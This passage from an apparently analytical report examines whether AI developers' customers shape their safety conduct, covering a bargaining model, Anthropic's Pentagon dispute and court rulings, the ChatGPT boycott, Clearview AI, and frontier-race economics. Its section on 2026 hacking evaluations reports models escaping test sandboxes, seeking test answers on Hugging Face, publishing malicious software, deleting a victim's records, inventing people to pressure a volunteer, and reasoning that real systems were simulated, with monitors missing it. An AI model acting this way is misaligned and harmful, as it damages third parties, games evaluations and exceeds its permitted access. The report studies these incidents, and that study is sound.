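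The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency may add its own safety training before the agencies compete for customers. The provider bears no liability for accidents and suffers no damage to its reputation, so it gains from a safer model only because the agencies will pay more for one.

The following example uses a simple case of Tsoy's equations. Ten agencies each lose $1 million a year to accidents, do no safety training themselves, and pay the provider a flat subscription. The agencies and the provider have equal bargaining power, so the provider receives half of whatever its safety work saves them. The figures are in millions of dollars and ignore any business the agencies take from each other.

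| Provider's safety spending | Agencies' accident costs | Extra fees to provider | Provider's net gain | Net gain for provider and agencies together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 4.50 |
| 7 | 1.25 | 4.38 | −2.63 | 1.75 |

The provider spends $1 million, although $3 million would be best for the group as a whole. The extra $2 million would save the agencies another $2.5 million, but the provider would collect only half of that. The agencies would gladly share the cost if they could agree in advance, but they bargain separately, after the provider has spent the money.

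A provider has more reason to invest in safety when its market is larger, because a single improvement makes the model safer for every customer. With 20 such agencies instead of ten, the safety spending that is best for the provider rises to $3 million. Competition also leads the agencies themselves to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, since an agency with fewer accidents can take business from the others. In Tsoy's model, a provider invests less in safety when it charges for each piece of text, as Anthropic mostly does, than when it charges subscriptions.

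Suppose every dollar an agency loses to accidents comes with $9 of harm to outsiders who never make a claim. Raising the provider's spending from $1 million to $3 million would spare them $22.5 million. The provider would still spend $1 million, because nobody represents the outsiders in the bargaining. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves out direct harm from accidents, though an appendix considers it. A regulator could close some of the gap with minimum standards, fines or subsidies, but standards and fines reduce profits, and the provider may leave the market if they are too strict.

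The assumption that providers lose no reputation does not fit Anthropic well. Newspapers name Claude when a criminal misuses it, and the company has warned investors about liability beyond the limits in its contracts. Its motive to prevent accidents should therefore be stronger than the table suggests. (Tsoy found similar results when the provider was liable.) A more serious limitation is that the model covers frequent, modest errors that more training data can reduce, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The model supports Amodei's view that business customers reward a safer product, but only for safety that they can observe and would lose money without.

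### Founders before customers

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough, according to several former employees who spoke to Nolan (2026) for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Some added that Amodei and Altman did not get on. The company had a safety team before it had a product to sell, and most of its early staff came from the AI safety community.

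Business customers cannot have caused a culture that existed before they arrived. The culture may even have attracted them, as when Salesforce's customers favoured Claude because they already thought it more secure. If so, researchers who compared Anthropic with a consumer-facing firm would mistake its founders' habits for an effect of its customers. Customers could still help those habits survive by making them profitable. In the retention dispute, Anthropic itself planned stricter monitoring, and the plan survived in a form that customers had changed.

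An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which it shows that careful development can be profitable and other companies have to compete on safety too. OpenAI's August system is modest evidence of such a race. OpenAI had previously checked each interaction separately for customers with zero retention, but two months after Anthropic's rule it announced monitoring across interactions. However, it marketed the new system on privacy, as a way to avoid what Anthropic was asking of its customers. OpenAI's models were also becoming more capable, so it might have built the system without Anthropic's example.

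Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, is more suspicious in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026). He accepts that Anthropic had good reason to release Mythos cautiously, but asks why a company that thought the model so dangerous was selling a version of it two months later. He argues that Anthropic's faith in its own commitment to safety gives it "license to aggressively favor its business". This could be true even if its leaders are sincere, because if they believe the world is safer with Anthropic ahead of its competitors, almost anything that keeps it there will look to them like a safety measure.

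The hidden downgrades fit this reading well, because limiting help with AI development protects both national security and Anthropic's lead. The June retention rule fits less well, because it annoyed Microsoft and the banks and gave OpenAI something to advertise against. A company that used safety only as a cover for business would be unlikely to start with such a rule. The exemption Anthropic granted in September is easier to explain as a commercial decision.

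Some of Anthropic's former allies now oppose it. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher, resigned in September 2026 because he thought the company was reckless to keep developing advanced AI. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November, he joined more than 100 people outside its San Francisco headquarters in a protest calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Three former employees and two other people who know the company also said that it had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew to more than 5,000 staff.

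Adler was reporting other people's opinions, and former employees may be unhappier than those who stayed. The effects of growth are also hard to separate from customers' influence, since Anthropic hired most of those people while its sales were growing rapidly. But the critics' main complaint is that Anthropic is building such powerful models at all. Its business customers have never objected to that, and in the retention dispute they were negotiating for access to the most powerful ones.

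## Selling AI to the military and the police

The US military wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on what the military could do with Claude, whereas the banks had negotiated over who could read the records of their work with it. When Anthropic refused the military's demand in February 2026, the government tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and defence contractors. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and many ChatGPT users deleted the app in protest.

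### The two refused uses

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts of the quarrel that followed.

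Anthropic had already relaxed its rules for this customer. The military's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, which Anthropic's commercial terms restricted. The military also had its own version of the model, Claude Gov, which lacked the safeguards that can interrupt a harmful request. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts. This fits the fourth prediction, that government buyers win exemptions from safeguards.

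Two limits remained, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine decides whom to kill. Both were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law was written without AI's capabilities in mind. For example, an agency might lawfully buy the location records of millions of phones. Its analysts could study only a few of the owners, but a model could compile a profile of every one.

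On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept and said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

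The contract mattered little to Anthropic's finances. The company takes in $200 million in less than two days, at its average rate of sales in the first nine months of 2026. The ban on contractors was far more dangerous, because many of Anthropic's business customers also work for the government. More than 100 of them contacted Anthropic with "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court it could lose several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. Anthropic had an interest in giving a high figure, but its customers' alarm was real. The government also has powers that ordinary customers lack, and it used them in June 2026 to suspend Fable 5.

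The founders' convictions explain Anthropic's refusal to drop the limits better than its customer base does. The company told the court that dropping them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It refused a customer that could do it great damage, before the public had shown any sign of rewarding the refusal.

### The government's case

The Pentagon mainly argued that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how to conduct lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If so, his objection was reasonable, because a commander facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company's approval.

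*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) gives the view of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks the military cannot base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system.

Michael also warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could sabotage a military operation by disabling Claude or changing its behaviour. The evidence does not support this. Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly alter a future model before delivery.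 That is harder to rule out, because tests can miss behaviour that a developer has hidden.

However, officials did not act as though they feared sabotage. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." By April, several agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

The argument about who decides gives the Pentagon a good reason to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. But that argument does not justify barring a company that makes engine parts for the air force from using Claude to write its advertisements.

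Anthropic's rival OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not receive the label. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

### Two laws, two courts

Anthropic (2026) explained in a court filing that the Pentagon made two designations under different laws. One uses a military procurement law, and Anthropic challenged that designation in California. The other uses the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go to a federal appeals court in Washington, DC. The two courts have disagreed throughout.

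| Date in 2026 | Who | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California court | Blocked Trump's order and the procurement-law designation while the case continued |
| 8 April | Washington appeals court | Refused to pause the designation under the 2018 act |
| 27 August | California court | Ruled the procurement-law designation and the wider bans unlawful |
| 3 September | Pentagon | Said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk |
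| 25 September | Washington appeals court | Upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one |

In April the appeals court agreed that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But the court was unwilling to interfere with how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, and thought the financial risk to one company was relatively small.

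In August the California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment. She relied heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed the company's increasingly hostile statements to the press among the reasons for the designation. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

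A week later Michael insisted that the label still applied, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026) reports. The designation under the 2018 act was still in force, so he was not necessarily defying the court.

The appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The majority and Lin disagreed largely about unpredictability. She noted that all such models are hard to inspect, so this could not be a reason to single out Anthropic. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges had suggested that an unpredictable model and a supplier the government distrusts were together enough to justify the label, according to Bloomberg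 Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same two judges formed the majority in September.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has overturned similar rulings in the government's favor in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

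### The ChatGPT boycott

On 28 February, the day after OpenAI reached its agreement, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower. The usual daily change was about 9%. US downloads of ChatGPT fell 13%, and Claude rose to first place in Apple's App Store.

A 295% rise in uninstalls can mean that ChatGPT lost only a small share of its users. Suppose the app has 100 million US users, and on an ordinary day 100,000 people delete it and 150,000 download it. After the agreement, 395,000 delete it and 130,500 download it. The app loses 264,500 users that day, or about 0.3% of the total, instead of gaining 50,000. At the same rate, it would lose less than 4% in two weeks. Some of those who delete the app may also keep using ChatGPT in a web browser.

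ChatGPT kept growing despite the boycott. By June it had become the fastest app to reach a billion monthly users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). But its market share fell from more than half at the start of the year to 46.4% in early June, according to Sensor Tower figures in the Russian technology site Ferra.ru's *Доля ChatGPT на рынке ИИ-помощников впервые упала ниже 50%* (2026). Gemini had 27.7% and Claude had 10.3%.

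The boycott may have contributed to the fall in ChatGPT's market share, but ChatGPT had also begun to show advertisements. Gemini's popularity suggests that the boycott was not the main cause. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports that consumers were increasingly choosing Gemini. Google was also supplying Gemini to the Pentagon, so someone who left ChatGPT over military work would have had little reason to switch to it.

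Even so, it was unusual for users to protest over possible harm to other people, whom the government might watch or kill. In the older studies, the public did little to punish companies that harmed third parties. Many of these users may have felt personally threatened, though, since mass surveillance of Americans would include ChatGPT's American users.

### What OpenAI's amendment changed

OpenAI announced new terms on 2 March, three days after reaching the agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the new terms followed a widespread backlash over domestic surveillance, and that the two sides had not yet formally signed them. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) prints the main passages of both versions.

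| Subject | Original terms | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | Unchanged |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, as consistent with existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking of Americans with such data |
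| Military intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency | Not mentioned | Would need a new agreement, according to OpenAI |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Unchanged |

The rule on purchased data is the most important change. The Pentagon could have argued that the original terms let it legally buy phone-location records and use the model to identify Americans who had attended a protest. Doing so would now breach the contract. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the first version had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about how AI might enable legal surveillance, according to TechRadar.

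The amendment therefore changed the substance of the contract, but it has gaps. The ban covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, which may leave room to use information about Americans that turns up during a search for foreigners. Lawyers could also dispute whether the reference to applicable laws limits the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. The exclusion of the National Security Agency appears only in OpenAI's description of what the Pentagon had "affirmed", not in the new contract language that OpenAI published.

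The backlash changed nothing on weapons. OpenAI maintains that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because the models run only in the cloud, and such weapons need a model on board. Running only in the cloud makes some uses harder, but a drone with a data link could in principle take instructions from a distant computer.

OpenAI does have one advantage over Anthropic's earlier arrangement. It runs its own safety filters on the military's use of its models and has staff with security clearance involved, so it has a chance of noticing a breach. Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov were stricter, but the company had no way to see whether the military obeyed them. OpenAI's controls were not a result of the boycott, since they were already in the original agreement.

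Outsiders cannot check any of this. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told TechRadar that "layers of opacity" will severely hinder efforts to understand the effects of military AI. OpenAI published more of the contract's wording in response to criticism, but the public will probably never see how the Pentagon uses the model.

The amendment is also awkward for the Pentagon's position. Days after punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to lawful uses, the Pentagon accepted a limit on tracking Americans with legally purchased data. It may have been more flexible because it had just lost one supplier and did not want to lose another. Axios suggests that the OpenAI deal was at risk if nobody addressed the surveillance concerns.

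### Google and Project Maven

Google had faced a similar dispute in 2018, mainly with its own staff, over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against the company's part in it, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

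Google removed both pledges in February 2025. Its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. Google had an enormous public audience both when it made the pledges and when it dropped them, so its type of customer cannot explain the reversal. Staff pressure led Google to make the pledges but did not stop it from dropping them once its view of military work changed. After Google withdrew from Project Maven, the project continued with other contractors, including Palantir.

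### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company that sells face recognition to the police, had far less to fear from the public. It copied billions of photographs from social networks and other websites without asking the people in them. A police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and receive other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from.

Few people outside law enforcement had heard of Clearview until January 2020, when the journalist Kashmir Hill described it in the *New York Times*. The company said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its product in the past year. The business address on its website did not exist. When Hill asked police officers to run her photograph through the system, Clearview contacted them to ask whether they were talking to the press.

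Google could have built such a tool much earlier. In 2011 its chairman, Eric Schmidt, said Google had held back this kind of face recognition because people could use it "in a very bad way". A little-known start-up later took the risk that a company with a huge public audience had declined. This fits the first prediction, although Clearview's founders may simply have been bolder than Google's managers.

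Clearview's customers had little reason to object, because the people who might suffer from its mistakes were third parties. Randal Reid spent almost a week in jail in 2022 after police in Georgia arrested him for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. Louisiana investigators had relied on a Clearview match.

Public exposure brought Clearview lawsuits, fines and demands from social networks that it stop copying their pictures. The company said in 2020 that it would stop selling to private companies, and a settlement in 2022 barred it from selling its database to most private businesses in the United States. Clearview could do without these customers. It continued to sell to the police, its main buyers, and its collection grew from about 3 billion photographs in 2020 to more than 30 billion by 2024, according to the Dutch data protection authority.

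Clearview is an extreme case, and other companies without a consumer product have behaved differently. IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Amazon stopped selling its version to the police that week, at first for a year. Both companies could afford to drop those sales because they had large businesses that did not depend on face recognition, while Clearview had little else to sell.

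## AI models that broke into real systems during tests

In 2026 four AI developers had nearly the same accident, which makes them a better comparison than the companies that sold face recognition. Those companies differed in so many ways that it is hard to tell whether their customers explain their conduct. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all hired Irregular, a security company, to measure how well their models could hack. The models were supposed to attack a fictional company inside a closed test environment, but a faulty setup left some tests open to the internet, and models from all four developers broke into real organisations' systems.

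The victims were third parties in every case, while the developers' customers ranged from Anthropic's businesses to Meta's public and advertisers.

### How the incidents became public

The first disclosure that summer came on 16 July, when Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had escaped from an isolated environment during a test the company was running itself, and had looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July.

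Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents within a day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It told Irregular and the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two victims it could reach had not noticed anything.

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents in evaluations run by outside testers. Meta confirmed its own case the next day, after the news site The Information had reported it, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Google waited until 18 September, when it confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* story about three break-ins in May. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Irregular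 says it notified all the affected developers in late July. Anthropic's search probably brought its competitors' incidents to light too, because Irregular had not known about the fault before then.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a separate incident in its *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

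| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | Who made it public | Delay after the developer or tester knew | What outsiders could examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | 1 day | Reports by OpenAI, the victim and two independent groups |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July | 6 days | Long accounts and one transcript; METR has wider access |
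| Anthropic, fourth | January | Anthropic, August | Anthropic, September | 1–6 weeks | A short summary; METR has wider access |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models at AISI | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | AISI, 4 August | 7 days | Technical report; METR review planned |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | By late July | Irregular notified OpenAI | OpenAI, 4 August | About a week | OpenAI's announcement |
| Meta, Irregular's test | By late July | Irregular notified Meta | The Information, then Meta, 5 August | About a week | A brief press statement |
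| Google, Irregular's test | May | Irregular notified Google | *Wall Street Journal*, then Google, 18 September | About 7 weeks | A brief press statement |

The delays for Meta and Google are accurate only if both companies first learned of the incidents from Irregular. If Google noticed in May, it said nothing for four months.

### Anthropic's second account

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, so they had some reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise.

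Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it restarted the models from various points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 had published malicious software that 15 real systems then installed. The model behaved almost the same when given clearer evidence that the internet was real, and stopped only when that evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

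The reruns also undermined the most reassuring part of the July account, that one model had stopped its attack after working out that its target was real. Anthropic had presented this as grounds for cautious optimism, but the same model carried on in most of the reruns. The September assessment disclosed that another model had deleted some of a victim's records. In July, Anthropic had mentioned stolen login details and access to a database, but no deletion.

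Anthropic found the fourth incident because it had agreed to an outside review by METR. While collecting transcripts for the review, its staff noticed a group that their first search had missed. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The review agreement lasts eight weeks, with an option to extend, and lets METR interview employees, who may share confidential information.

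Anthropic published evidence against its own first account, which is a good sign of a learning culture. Its monitoring looks worse. The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning would still have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

### What OpenAI missed and left out

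OpenAI at first disclosed much less detail than Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in. Fortune (2026) noted that in late July Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier announcement. OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August, and the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research released their own investigation the same day.

OpenAI admitted that it had missed early signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, both of which the test rules forbade. Agents then caused an outage in early July. The leaders who handled it did not understand what the team had seen, and the information did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. OpenAI repaired the damage and restarted its hacking tests, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

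Another episode became public only when outside researchers, led by the Nightingale Collective, reported in September that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed this and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

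After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some training and tightened its test environments. But it also dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This may not have reduced the amount of monitoring. A more specific concern is that the written reasoning of OpenAI's next model, Astra, revealed much less about possible misbehaviour. Investigators had used such reasoning to reconstruct the July attack. In a letter to OpenAI, the US senator Blumenthal (2026) complained that the company seemed to be putting performance and profit first, even though its changes could make a similar investigation harder.

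### Two brief statements and a discreet tester

In a statement, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and compared the incident to those at other companies. It did not name the victim. The Information reported that the model had also made changes to the victim's internal system.

Google said that its model had stopped after identifying the systems as belonging to real companies, and that Google had made sure the victims knew. It also said the break-ins had caused no damage and were not a case of misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). These claims may all be true, but Anthropic also played down misalignment and pointed to a model that had stopped, then changed its view after closer study. Without transcripts, outsiders cannot tell whether Google's conclusion would hold up under similar study.

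Irregular is itself an enterprise firm that sells tests to AI developers by contract, and it was among the least open of the companies involved. It wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not yet commented, so a reader could easily have concluded that only the developers that had already commented were affected. Irregular later confirmed that Google's incident had the same cause.

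Irregular also gave no total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. By contrast, AISI named the models, counted their actions and reported when it detected them. AISI does not sell its tests, so it had no clients to protect. Irregular's discretion is consistent with the idea that business relationships keep bad news private.

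### What the law required

No reporting rule seems to have covered these break-ins, although a robotaxi company must report even a minor crash to the US road-safety regulator. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States "wouldn't actually cover these events". California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, makes loss of control over a model reportable only if it causes death or injury.

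A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July would not have required developers to report any of the incidents in the table. The AI Kill Switch Act would require them to report certain events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a model that sabotages an order to shut down. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that the duty would apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". All the incidents in the table happened during structured testing. The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the law, although they had drafted the text before the attack became public.

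One argument for such an exemption is that testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and developers might test less if they had to report every instance. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting whatever stays inside the test environment and requiring a report when a model reaches an outsider's system. Ordinary laws on hacking and data protection may also apply, though victims can sue only if they know about the attack. According to The Record, neither Irregular nor its customers had said by August whether they had informed any regulator.

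Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements in September. The company would gain from a rule that made its competitors disclose as much as it had, but that doesn't make the rule a bad one.

### Explaining the differences

The developer that leans most towards business customers gave the fullest account of Irregular's tests, which fits Amodei's argument. OpenAI's record fits it less well, because OpenAI leans towards consumers but published a long technical report on the Hugging Face incident and let two independent groups investigate. The clearest difference is between these two companies and the two older, larger ones, and several things besides their customers could have caused it.

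Severity explains part of the difference in how much the companies published. Anthropic had to account for malicious software and deleted records, while Google reported no damage and may have thought it had little to report. But Meta published hardly more than Google, even though its model reportedly altered a victim's system.

Planned share sales fit the divide between disclosure and silence better than customer type does. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, and OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares. New investors may sue a company that hid a serious incident from them. Google's parent company and Meta were already listed, and a few small break-ins matter little to companies of their size. However, a planned sale also gives a company reason to avoid bad headlines, so it could have explained silence just as easily.

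Each disclosure also made the next one easier, or harder to avoid. OpenAI disclosed its case after Hugging Face had, and Anthropic says that OpenAI's announcement prompted its search. By August a developer could present its case as another example of a known problem, as Meta did. Google could have done the same but waited until a newspaper had the story.

A publicity stunt to show off powerful models seems unlikely, though some commentators suspected one, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. A stunt would probably not begin with an announcement by the victim, and Anthropic's September assessment is mostly about its models' bad judgement and the failure of its own tests to detect it. However, OpenAI used its first announcement to invite security teams to apply for access to its models, whose abilities it described as "state-of-the-art".

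Four companies are too few to show which explanation is right. Even if customers made no difference and the order of openness were random, the most business-leaning company would come first a quarter of the time. The companies also influenced one another, so they provide less evidence than four independent cases would.

The comparison also leaves out developers that never reported an incident, including enterprise firms such as IBM and Cohere. They may have reported none only because they ran fewer tests or searched fewer records. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 runs to search would have a 19% chance of finding at least one.

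## Which developers reach the frontier

IBM and Cohere may have had no break-ins to report because their models were less able to carry them out. Developers with the most capable models pose most of the danger to third parties, so it matters whether caution keeps a company from developing such models.

### Google before ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot, first called Meena and later LaMDA, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two Google researchers who worked on it, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, asked the company to let outside researchers use it, to build it into the Google Assistant and to offer a public demonstration. Executives refused several times, at least once because they thought the chatbot didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, which republishes a *Wall Street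 Journal* report.

In May 2021 Google showed the public two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA played Pluto and a paper aeroplane. A year later it considered releasing LaMDA. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed LaMDA was sentient, says Google dropped the idea after his views caused controversy inside the company. In August 2022 Google let people try LaMDA in a few structured scenarios, which Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* describes.

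OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and about a week later Google's staff asked their executives whether the company had lost its edge. Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" because it faced much more "reputational risk" if it gave people wrong information, CNBC reported. He and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, feared that a chatbot's mistakes would make people trust Google's other products less.

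This fits the first prediction, that exposure to the public makes a firm careful. OpenAI was much less well known and sold access to its models to other companies, such as Replika. But Google was also protecting its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. People who get an answer from a chatbot may not look at search results.

Google soon became less cautious. In December it declared a "code red", according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). In January the *New York Times* described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Google would use a fast-track process called the Green Lane to push the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. *Google will recalibrate the risk of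 releasing AI*, a forum post, quotes the article and Sam Altman's response that "'recalibrate' means 'increase' obviously". Altman promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful, but two years later it released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

Google's risk appetite changed between November 2022 and January 2023. Its customers were the same, so they cannot explain the change, but a competitor's success can. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February, and the preview contained factual mistakes.

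Google had also lost staff because of the delay. De Freitas and Shazeer had wanted to release the chatbot, and after Google refused, they left in late 2021, although Pichai personally asked them to stay. They founded Character.AI, a company with less to lose, and built a riskier product there. Families later sued the company over its chatbots.

### How competition could favour risk-takers

Competition might put the less cautious developers in front even if no company ever changed its mind about risk. The argument has four steps:

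1. Caution takes time. A developer that tests a model for longer, or holds it back, releases it later.
2. Many buyers want the best model available, so whoever releases first wins customers.
3. Customers bring money and data, and success attracts staff. All of these help to build the next model.
4. After several rounds, the developers at the front will mostly be those that accepted more risk.

Suppose two developers finish equally good models on the same day. Each model stays current for 12 months, and over that time buyers spend $20 billion on the two at a steady rate. The hasty developer releases its model at once. The careful one tests for three months, during which its competitor collects $5 billion. They then share the remaining $15 billion equally. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how much each has for its next model and how three changes would affect the result.

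| Situation | Hasty developer | Careful developer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers are indifferent to caution | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Careful developer wins two-thirds of sales after its release | 10 | 10 |
| Careful developer has $5 billion from another business | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| A law makes both wait three months | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Buyers can offset the penalty for caution, but in this example they would have to give the careful developer two-thirds of later sales. If that developer tested for only six weeks, 57% would be enough.

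Haste can also cause expensive accidents. If the hasty developer has a 10% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage, it loses $5 billion on average and its advantage disappears. But if it would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, leaving the victims to bear the rest, its average loss is only $2 billion and it still comes out ahead.

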